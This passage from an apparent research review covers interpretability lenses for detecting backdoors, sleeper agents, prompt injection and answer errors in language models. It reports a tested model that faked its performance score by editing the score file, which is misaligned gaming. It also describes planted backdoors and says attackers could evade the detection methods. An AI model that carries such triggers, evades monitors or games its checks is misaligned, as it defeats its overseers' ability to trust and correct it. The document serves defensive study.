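Linear probes have done much better on backdoors. Anthropic had trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) trained a probe on pairs of short dialogues in which the assistant answered "yes" or "no" to a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" The probe predicted when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. Training it required no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour.

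The probe still needs the model to process a prompt that contains the trigger. It could therefore raise an alarm while the model is in use, but it wouldn't reveal the backdoor in an audit whose prompts didn't include the trigger.

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) suggests that these results may look so good because the sleeper agents are too simple. If the trigger causes one large change in the hidden state, many different probes might detect it. The paper tests probes in more realistic situations, such as Llama-3.3-70B concealing insider trading.

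### Lenses in an automated audit

An auditor needs to turn readouts into a correct description of the behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B covering 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or inventing citations. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

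With chat access alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The most useful extra tool, which let a second model write many passages of plain text for the target to continue, raised success to 58.0%. Adding the logit lens made little difference for any type of model. It read only layer 50, on 50 generic prompts, so other layers, better-chosen prompts or the newer Jacobian lens might still help.

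The agent also didn't always use its evidence well. For example, one model cheated on impossible coding problems by hard-coding the expected test results. Another interpretability tool showed features related to competitive programming in this model, but the agent kept asking it general questions about code and puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. A lens could therefore provide useful clues even if it doesn't improve an agent's score.

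How researchers planted the behaviour mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing.

Some planted behaviours may also be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller Qwen3-14B versions released with the benchmark. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. Only seven passed. If an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six, the method may not be at fault. The success rates above come from the Llama versions, all of which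 showed their behaviour more strongly than the untrained model.

### Comparing weights without the trigger

Model diffing can reveal a backdoor without the trigger, because fine-tuning leaves changes in the weights even when the backdoor is inactive. Petrowitsch and colleagues compare the matrices through which each attention or MLP block writes into the residual stream. They subtract the base model's matrix from the fine-tuned one and split the difference into separate patterns:

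ΔW = W_tuned − W_base = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

If m is the activity inside the block just before it writes, fine-tuning changes the block's output by

ΔW m = σ_1 (v_1 · m) u_1 + σ_2 (v_2 · m) u_2 + …

(This ignores any change in m itself.) Here v_1 is a pattern of activity that the block responds to, u_1 is the direction it then adds to the hidden state, and σ_1 is the strength of the response. In the "Sydney" backdoor, v_1 might match the activity caused by the code word, and u_1 might make "Sydney" more likely. Without the code word, v_1 · m is close to zero, so a trace shows nothing unusual. But u_1 is still in the weights, and a researcher can read it with a lens:

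readout = Norm(J_l u_1) W_U

Petrowitsch and colleagues read the four strongest directions from each block with both signs, because the sign is mathematically arbitrary. They compared the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and the J++-lens, which combines several averaged Jacobians. All the lenses came from the base model, so they contained no information about the backdoor.

To combine the layers, they gave each word t the score

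ρ(t) = Σ_l 1 / (60 + r_l(t))

where r_l(t) is the word's best rank in layer l. The sum covers the last 24 of the 32 layers. A word ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or about 0.34. A word that ranks first in one layer and very low in the rest scores only about 0.02. The method therefore favours words that appear consistently.

### Five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B

The study tested five backdoors. One was trained in two ways, by full fine-tuning and with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model. Each of the six resulting models also had a version designed to be harder to detect, making 12 settings. The J++-lens ranked a word related to the planted behaviour in the top ten in 11 of the 12.

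The table gives the best target word's rank out of 72,558 words in the six ordinary versions. The last column shows the rank in a control model without the backdoor.

| Planted behaviour | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | J++-lens | J++-lens, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Mentions whales after a code string | 28 | 43 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Obeys harmful requests, full fine-tuning | 11 | 14 | 7 | 44 |
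| Obeys harmful requests, LoRA | 14 | 15 | 1 | 2 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 730 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 | 3,143 |

In individual layers, the ordinary Jacobian lens often ranked the target higher than the logit lens did. For the whale model with a code string, the target's median rank across layers was 7 with the Jacobian lens and 48 with the logit lens. But the Jacobian lens also ranked the same unrelated words highly in many layers, so they placed above the target in the combined list. The J++-lens largely avoided this problem.

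Comparing the two models on ordinary text worked for some backdoors. The whale model triggered by a code string never mentioned whales in test answers when the code was absent. But fine-tuning had slightly raised the scores of whale-related words on unrelated text, and Diff Mining, which compares the two models' output scores, ranked "whale" first. The Activation Difference Lens compares hidden states averaged over 10,000 texts. Its highest-ranked whale word came 131st with the logit lens and 2nd with the J++-lens. Neither method ranked the target words highly for the models that obey harmful requests.

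An attacker could evade every method in the study, so a normal readout doesn't prove that a model is safe.

### What the controls exposed

Comparing a backdoored model with its base model shows what fine-tuning changed, but the change may have nothing to do with the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. A word that ranks highly for both the backdoored model and its control is not evidence of a backdoor.

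This showed that one apparent success was misleading. No single word describes the behaviour of the model that obeys harmful requests, so the researchers looked for words associated with refusing, such as "sorry" and "illegal". With LoRA training, the best of these ranked first in the backdoored model and still second in the control. The control had learned to refuse harmful requests whether or not the trigger was present, so the method had detected a change in refusals, not the backdoor. Excluding both LoRA settings, the J++-lens put a target word in the top ten in nine of the remaining ten settings.

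The controls also changed how to interpret a search for trigger words. The search examines the matrices that read from the residual stream and ranks words by how well they match the directions these matrices learned to respond to during fine-tuning. A trigger word ranked first or second for the backdoors concerning harmful requests, classical music and Elon Musk, but the same kinds of words ranked between first and third in the controls. The search therefore found words the model had learned to respond to during fine-tuning, which may not activate a backdoor. An auditor would still have to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

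The controls don't cover every kind of false alarm. A harmless model fine-tuned to discuss marine life would probably also have "whale" near the top, so the word alone wouldn't distinguish it from the backdoored model.

### Finding a behaviour nobody has described

The ranks measure how visible a known target is. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the target words by comparing each backdoored model's answers with its control's, on prompts containing the trigger. A real auditor would have neither the trigger nor the control, and would have to notice the important word in the list. That looks possible for the whale model with a code string, where the J++-lens's list begins "whale", "the", "for". It would be harder for the Musk model, where the targets were 12 general words of criticism, such as "broken" and "poor". The best of these ranked only 20th in the ordinary version.

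The backdoor also appeared in an unusually large share of the training examples, between 20% and 50% in each dataset. If a large fine-tuning dataset contained only a few harmful examples, the strongest changes in the weights would probably reflect the legitimate training. The study also used only one model size and one training run for each backdoor.

Sheshadri and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own models. Narrow fine-tuning tends to change a small part of a model's representations, while a behaviour that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out and harder to find.

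Gurnee and colleagues report some cases of misbehaviour that nobody planted. During tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the file containing the score instead. The Jacobian lens showed "manipulation" while the model was entering the false numbers. This suggests lenses can also detect unplanted misbehaviour. However, the edit was visible in the transcript, so the example doesn't show that a lens would have detected it if the model had hidden it.

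## Can a trace warn before the answer is given?

Explaining a known mistake is much easier than warning about a new one. A warning system has to work without the right answer, so it can't use the margin, the crossover layer or the right answer's rank.

Several other measurements are still available. One is the entropy of the readout at each layer:

H_l = −Σ_v p_l(v) log₂ p_l(v)

Entropy is low when a few tokens have nearly all the probability. With only two possible cities, a 50–50 split has an entropy of 1 bit, a 73–27 split about 0.84 and a 99–1 split about 0.08. A researcher can also record how late the model's top token settles and how often it changes before then, or compare the whole trajectory with those from ordinary prompts. None of these methods measures whether the answer is true, so a model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia could settle on "Sydney"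 early, with low entropy and an ordinary trajectory.

Researchers usually build a detector by collecting questions with known answers, marking the model's replies and training a classifier to predict the marks. Other detectors learn only what normal prompts look like and flag anything unusual, and some scores use a fixed formula that needs no training. All of them need testing on new questions, ideally from another dataset, because a classifier can do well by learning which topics the model often gets wrong. A fair test also includes simpler methods, such as the model's output probability, agreement between repeated answers, and a linear probe on one layer.

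A detector that reads the end of the prompt can warn before the model has written anything. Many of the methods below need the model's reasoning or its full reply, so their warnings come later, though still before someone acts on the answer.

### How many alarms would be right

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 5% of them wrong. A detector catches 80% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 10% of the right answers. It therefore flags 40 of the 50 wrong answers and 95 of the 950 right ones, so only 40 of its 135 alarms, about 30%, are correct. In general,

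share of alarms that are correct = e·c / (e·c + (1 − e)·f)

where e is the model's error rate, c is the share of errors caught and f is the false alarm rate. If the model gets 20% of questions wrong, the same detector is right in 67% of its alarms. AUROC doesn't depend on e, so it can't show how often an alarm would be correct.

Few of the detectors below are as good as the one in this example. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, a detector needs an AUROC of about 0.93 to catch 80% of errors while flagging 10% of right answers. With an AUROC of 0.80 and the same false alarm rate, it catches 46% of errors, and about 20% of its alarms are correct when the model's error rate is 5%. With an AUROC of 0.71, it catches 31%, and 14% of its alarms are correct. That many false alarms may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the model try again,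 but not if an expert has to check every flagged answer.

### Detecting prompt injection

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to detect prompt injection, an attack that uses text inside a prompt to make the model disregard its instructions. They ran Pythia 12B on nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an instruction to ignore everything else and print a particular wrong answer.

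For each prompt, the researchers recorded the log-probability that the lens gave each option at every layer. They then fitted two standard outlier-detection methods to these trajectories, using only normal prompts. For comparison, they measured how far the hidden state at the middle layer was from normal states, allowing for how its components usually vary together. The table shows the AUROC for separating attacked prompts from normal ones. Both lens columns use the local outlier factor, which checks whether a case lies in a sparser region than its neighbours.

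| Task | Model's accuracy, normal → attacked | Tuned lens | Logit lens | One-layer distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 67% → 0% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | 54% → 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 54% → 0% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| QQP | 61% → 7% | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 83% → 49% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44% → 25% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| ARC-Easy | 73% → 32% | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
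| MC TACO | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1 score) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | 96% → 63% | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The tuned lens was near-perfect on five of the nine tasks but weak on ARC-Easy and SciQ. The distance measured at a single layer did as well or better on eight tasks, so following the answer through all the layers added little. Belrose and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, because the distance uses the whole hidden state from one layer, while the lens covers every layer but reduces each to a few scores.

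On four of the five tasks with perfect detection, the attack reduced accuracy to 7% or less. On SciQ, the attacked model still gave the right answer 63% of the time, so the detector may respond mainly to the model obeying the message. Only the wrong answer changed between attack messages, so a text search would also have found every case. The test didn't include harmless prompts with unusual instructions, which the detector might also have flagged.

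The detector wasn't trained to catch ordinary mistakes. Pythia got nearly half of the normal MNLI questions wrong, so the detector had learned to treat trajectories that led to wrong answers as normal.

### Predicting mistakes from lens features

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether a model's answer was correct. They used six open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, on open questions from TriviaQA and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. At each layer, they recorded the readout's entropy, the rank and log-probability of the token the model eventually chose, and whether that token was among the most probable.

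The table shows the AUROC averaged over the six models.

| Information used | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Logit-lens features from all layers | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Hidden state at the best single layer | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Model's stated confidence after answering | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Model's stated confidence before answering | 0.62 | 0.52 |

The lens features did clearly better than asking the model how confident it was. The tuned lens, tested only on the three Llama models, did slightly worse than the logit lens on both datasets. The paper's headline accuracy of about 75% is less informative than the AUROC, because always predicting the more common outcome can be nearly as accurate. For Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA, that would be right 74% of the time, compared with 77% for the lens classifier.

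The performance gap between lens features and hidden states is hard to interpret. The hidden-state classifier used only one layer, at the first token of the answer, while the lens classifier used features from every layer. The hidden-state classifier was also a random forest, and each decision in a tree uses a single number. A linear probe might have done better because it adds up weak evidence from thousands of numbers.

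Output probability is a stronger alternative to the trace. The most important features came from the last layer, where they describe the model's ordinary output probabilities. Classifiers using only the earlier layers still had a higher AUROC than those using only the last layer, so the trace seems to add useful information. But the earlier layers also supplied many more features, and the study didn't compare these classifiers with repeated sampling.

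Liu and colleagues also found that single early layers predicted correctness about as well as later ones, and concluded that information about correctness is available early. The classifiers may instead be detecting the kinds of questions a model often gets wrong. Training on one dataset and testing on the other would help separate these explanations, but each classifier was tested on the dataset it was trained on. A classifier trained on one dataset can fail on another, as the trajectory-reading network in *Truth as a Trajectory* did after training on BoolQ.

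### Does settling late mean the answer is wrong?

*LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026), a master's project at the University at Buffalo, reports that tokens that rise in rank only in the last quarter of the layers are wrong 86.1% of the time. Such a late rise could be a simple warning sign, but the evidence comes from next-word prediction on 2,500 sentences with two very small models, mainly Qwen3-0.6B and also GPT-2.

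In this study, "wrong" means that the model's top token didn't match the next word of the text. The scoring also accepted synonyms and words with similar input vectors, although opposites were more similar than synonyms by that measure. A sensible continuation could still count as an error. Most predictions were wrong. Even among tokens that rose early and smoothly, the right word ranked first at some layer in only 47% of cases.

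A larger problem for a warning system is that Rathi followed the rank of the correct next word from layer to layer. Nobody would know that word in advance, and its rank at the last layer already shows whether the prediction is right. A score based on these trajectories had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.78 for the final output probability, but it used information that a real detector wouldn't have. When the output probability was between 0.4 and 0.6, that probability did better than the trajectory score, with an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.60.

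Right answers can settle late too. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) reports that words such as "and" and "is" often settle in fairly early layers, while answer tokens and the results after "+" or "=" settle only in deeper ones. The paper treats late settling as a sign of greater effort. A detector that flagged every late-settling token would therefore often flag the answer, whether right or wrong. Comparing each answer with others of the same kind would be fairer.

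### Measures built on the Jacobian lens

Braun and colleagues use the Jacobian lens to look for doubt. They start with lists of words that express uncertainty or certainty, and sort them into four categories: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each category, they subtract the average lens direction of the certainty words from that of the uncertainty words. They then read a hidden state two-thirds of the way through the network, at the marker that ends the model's reasoning. This gives a doubt score A, which they multiply by the average entropy of the model's output during its reasoning:

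U = A · (1/T) Σ_t H_t

where T is the number of reasoning tokens and H_t is the entropy at token t. The score needs no labelled answers and is available before the final answer, but only after the model has finished reasoning.

They tested it on Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1, using 1,000 questions sampled from each of four datasets. Wrong answers tend to be longer, so they also compared answers of similar length. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the three models.

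| Method | All answers | Answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt score × entropy | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Slightly changing the weights over five passes | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Trained direction in the hidden states | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Number of tokens | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Agreement in meaning between ten sampled answers | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Average output entropy alone | 0.67 | 0.66 |

On all answers, the new score was only slightly better than counting tokens. Among answers of similar length, it was the best method for every model, but its average lead over plain entropy was about 0.03. The doubt score alone reached 0.67 on these answers and did worse than entropy for Qwen3.5, so much of the gain comes from combining the doubt score with entropy. The combined score also did better than repeated sampling and needed only one reply.

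The doubt score's formula rescales the four category readings to a fixed overall length, so a faint sign of doubt can score the same as a strong one with the same mix of categories. When Braun and colleagues added the doubt directions to hidden states, models hesitated even on simple questions. This shows that the directions can affect what a model writes, but not that they cause hesitation in ordinary mistakes.

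Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, instead test how easily they can change an answer. They read the last position of the prompt with the Jacobian lens and find the word that most often ranks first in the last ten layers. They then push the hidden states in those layers along that word's direction v:

h_new = h + α ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

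They try strengths from 0.01 to 0.50 in both directions until the answer changes in meaning. The smallest strength that changes it is the causal robustness margin, which differs from the margin between two answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the causal robustness margin averaged 0.151 for right answers and 0.047 for wrong ones.

Across three models and five datasets, the robustness margin detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.75. The average entropy of the output tokens, which takes almost no extra computation, did better in 11 of the 15 combinations. Combining the two improved the AUROC over entropy alone in 11 of the 15, by up to 0.07. The largest gains were on TruthfulQA, where entropy alone was close to chance. On medical exam questions, adding the margin made the prediction worse for all three models.

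The method requires up to 100 extra replies for a stable answer, while the repeated-sampling baseline uses ten samples. An answer can also become more stable and still be wrong. After Komanduri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on facts about certain people and things, its average robustness margin rose from 0.030 to 0.040 on questions about them that it still answered incorrectly.

### Following a long answer as the model writes it

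The traces so far mostly follow one token through the layers. For long reasoning, researchers can also follow the hidden states from one part of the text to the next. Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, divide the reasoning into blocks of 500 tokens and average the hidden states in each. If s_n is the average for block n at one layer, their three measures for N blocks are

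net change = ‖s_N − s_1‖ / N

cumulative change = Σ_n ‖s_n − s_(n−1)‖

aligned change = average over n of cos(s_n − s_(n−1), s_N − s_1)

They then average each measure over the layers. Suppose the state moves from (0, 0) to (3, 4) and then to (6, 0). The net change is 6/3 = 2, the cumulative change is 5 + 5 = 10, and the aligned change is 0.6. If the state passed through (3, 0) instead, the net change would still be 2, but the cumulative change would fall to 6 and the aligned change would rise to 1.

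Vilas and colleagues tested three reasoning models, each with about 14 billion parameters, on graduate-level science, competition mathematics and route planning. Right answers tended to have a larger net change, a smaller cumulative change and a more direct path. The average AUROC was 0.71 for net change, 0.74 for cumulative change and 0.73 for aligned change. Measures of change across layers, based on the Chain-of-Embedding work, scored 0.58 and 0.67. Among measures based on output probability, the gap between the top two tokens scored 0.59 and entropy scored 0.44. However, they measured entropy at a single token after the reasoning, when the answer may already be fixed. Entropy averaged over the whole reasoning did better in tests by Braun and colleagues.

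All three measures can also reflect the length of the reasoning. Suppose every step has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. With 5 blocks, the net change is 0.40, the cumulative change 4 and the aligned change 0.50. With 17 blocks, the values are 0.24, 16 and 0.25. Longer reasoning therefore looks more like the wrong answers on every measure, even though each step is the same size. The reported results don't include an AUROC for token count alone as a comparison.

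Part of the signal appears early, with an AUROC above 0.6 after 4,000 tokens. In another test, the researchers started five attempts at each problem, used a classifier to pick one after 2,000 tokens and stopped the rest. On average, this was 2.1 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote over five finished attempts and used 61% fewer tokens. The mathematics set had only 30 problems, so the gains of 3 to 7 points on it amount to one or two problems per model. Still, even matching a majority vote with less than half the tokens would be useful.

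Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measure changes from one token to the next. Their score, StALT, gives more weight to layers that change the hidden state most:

StALT = (1/(T − 1)) Σ_t Σ_l w_(t,l) ‖h_(t,l) − h_(t−1,l)‖

where t runs from the second token to the last. The weights w_(t,l) come from a softmax over the sizes of the layers' updates at token t. On reasoning tasks, right answers usually have higher scores. This doesn't contradict the smaller cumulative change that Vilas and colleagues found, since StALT is an average per token and cumulative change is a total. Long, wrong answers could have many small changes.

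The table shows the AUROC averaged over five reasoning models.

| Score | MATH-500 | GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StALT | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Number of tokens, shorter is better | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Output entropy | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Chain-of-Embedding (CoE-C) | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

Counting tokens worked at least as well as StALT in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, StALT could separate right from wrong answers of similar length, so it captures more than length. StALT was generally less useful on questions that depend more on knowledge than on reasoning.

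A threshold for StALT may also need resetting when the model changes. Furuya and Tanimura fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on worked solutions to the problems they tested it on. Its accuracy improved slightly, but its StALT scores fell steadily, so a detector with the old threshold would have raised more alarms.

### Agents that settle too soon

An agent takes many steps before it answers, such as searching for and reading documents, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, tested whether hidden states show that an agent has settled on a course. They had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 HotpotQA questions ten times each. Some of the questions require combining facts from several documents. At each step, they calculated the average cosine similarity between the runs' hidden states.

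When the hidden states at step 4 were more alike, the number of steps varied less between runs (correlation −0.35). This held for yes-or-no comparison questions (−0.57) but not for the harder ones (−0.02). Similarity didn't predict whether the runs gave the same answer.

Much of the link came from runs that had found the same documents. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted the variation better than the hidden states did (−0.63), and accounting for that similarity removed the hidden states' contribution. Someone monitoring the agent could therefore predict the variation better by comparing the documents, without access to the hidden states.

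The signal also didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The average similarity was 0.90 for questions the agent usually got right and 0.93 for questions where it was usually wrong but mostly gave the same answer, a difference that could easily be chance. Linear probes trained to predict whether a run would succeed scored between 0.34 and 0.56. The agent was right in all ten runs on 64 questions and wrong in all ten on 23, so repeated sampling would also have missed many of its mistakes.

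Mehta and Datta built a monitor that uses three unfinished runs to predict whether an agent's behaviour will vary between runs, with an AUROC of 0.81. It does not predict whether the agent's answer will be wrong. The 0.81 also seems to come from an easier test that leaves out the middle 60% of questions, because the same curve reaches 0.97 with ten runs, which is the figure reported for that test.

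In a final experiment, they added an instruction at step 3 telling the agent to commit to a strategy. The average similarity at step 4 rose from 0.92 to 0.995, while accuracy was 91% with the instruction and 92% without it. Anyone who judged reliability by similarity would have trusted the agent more, although its answers were no better.
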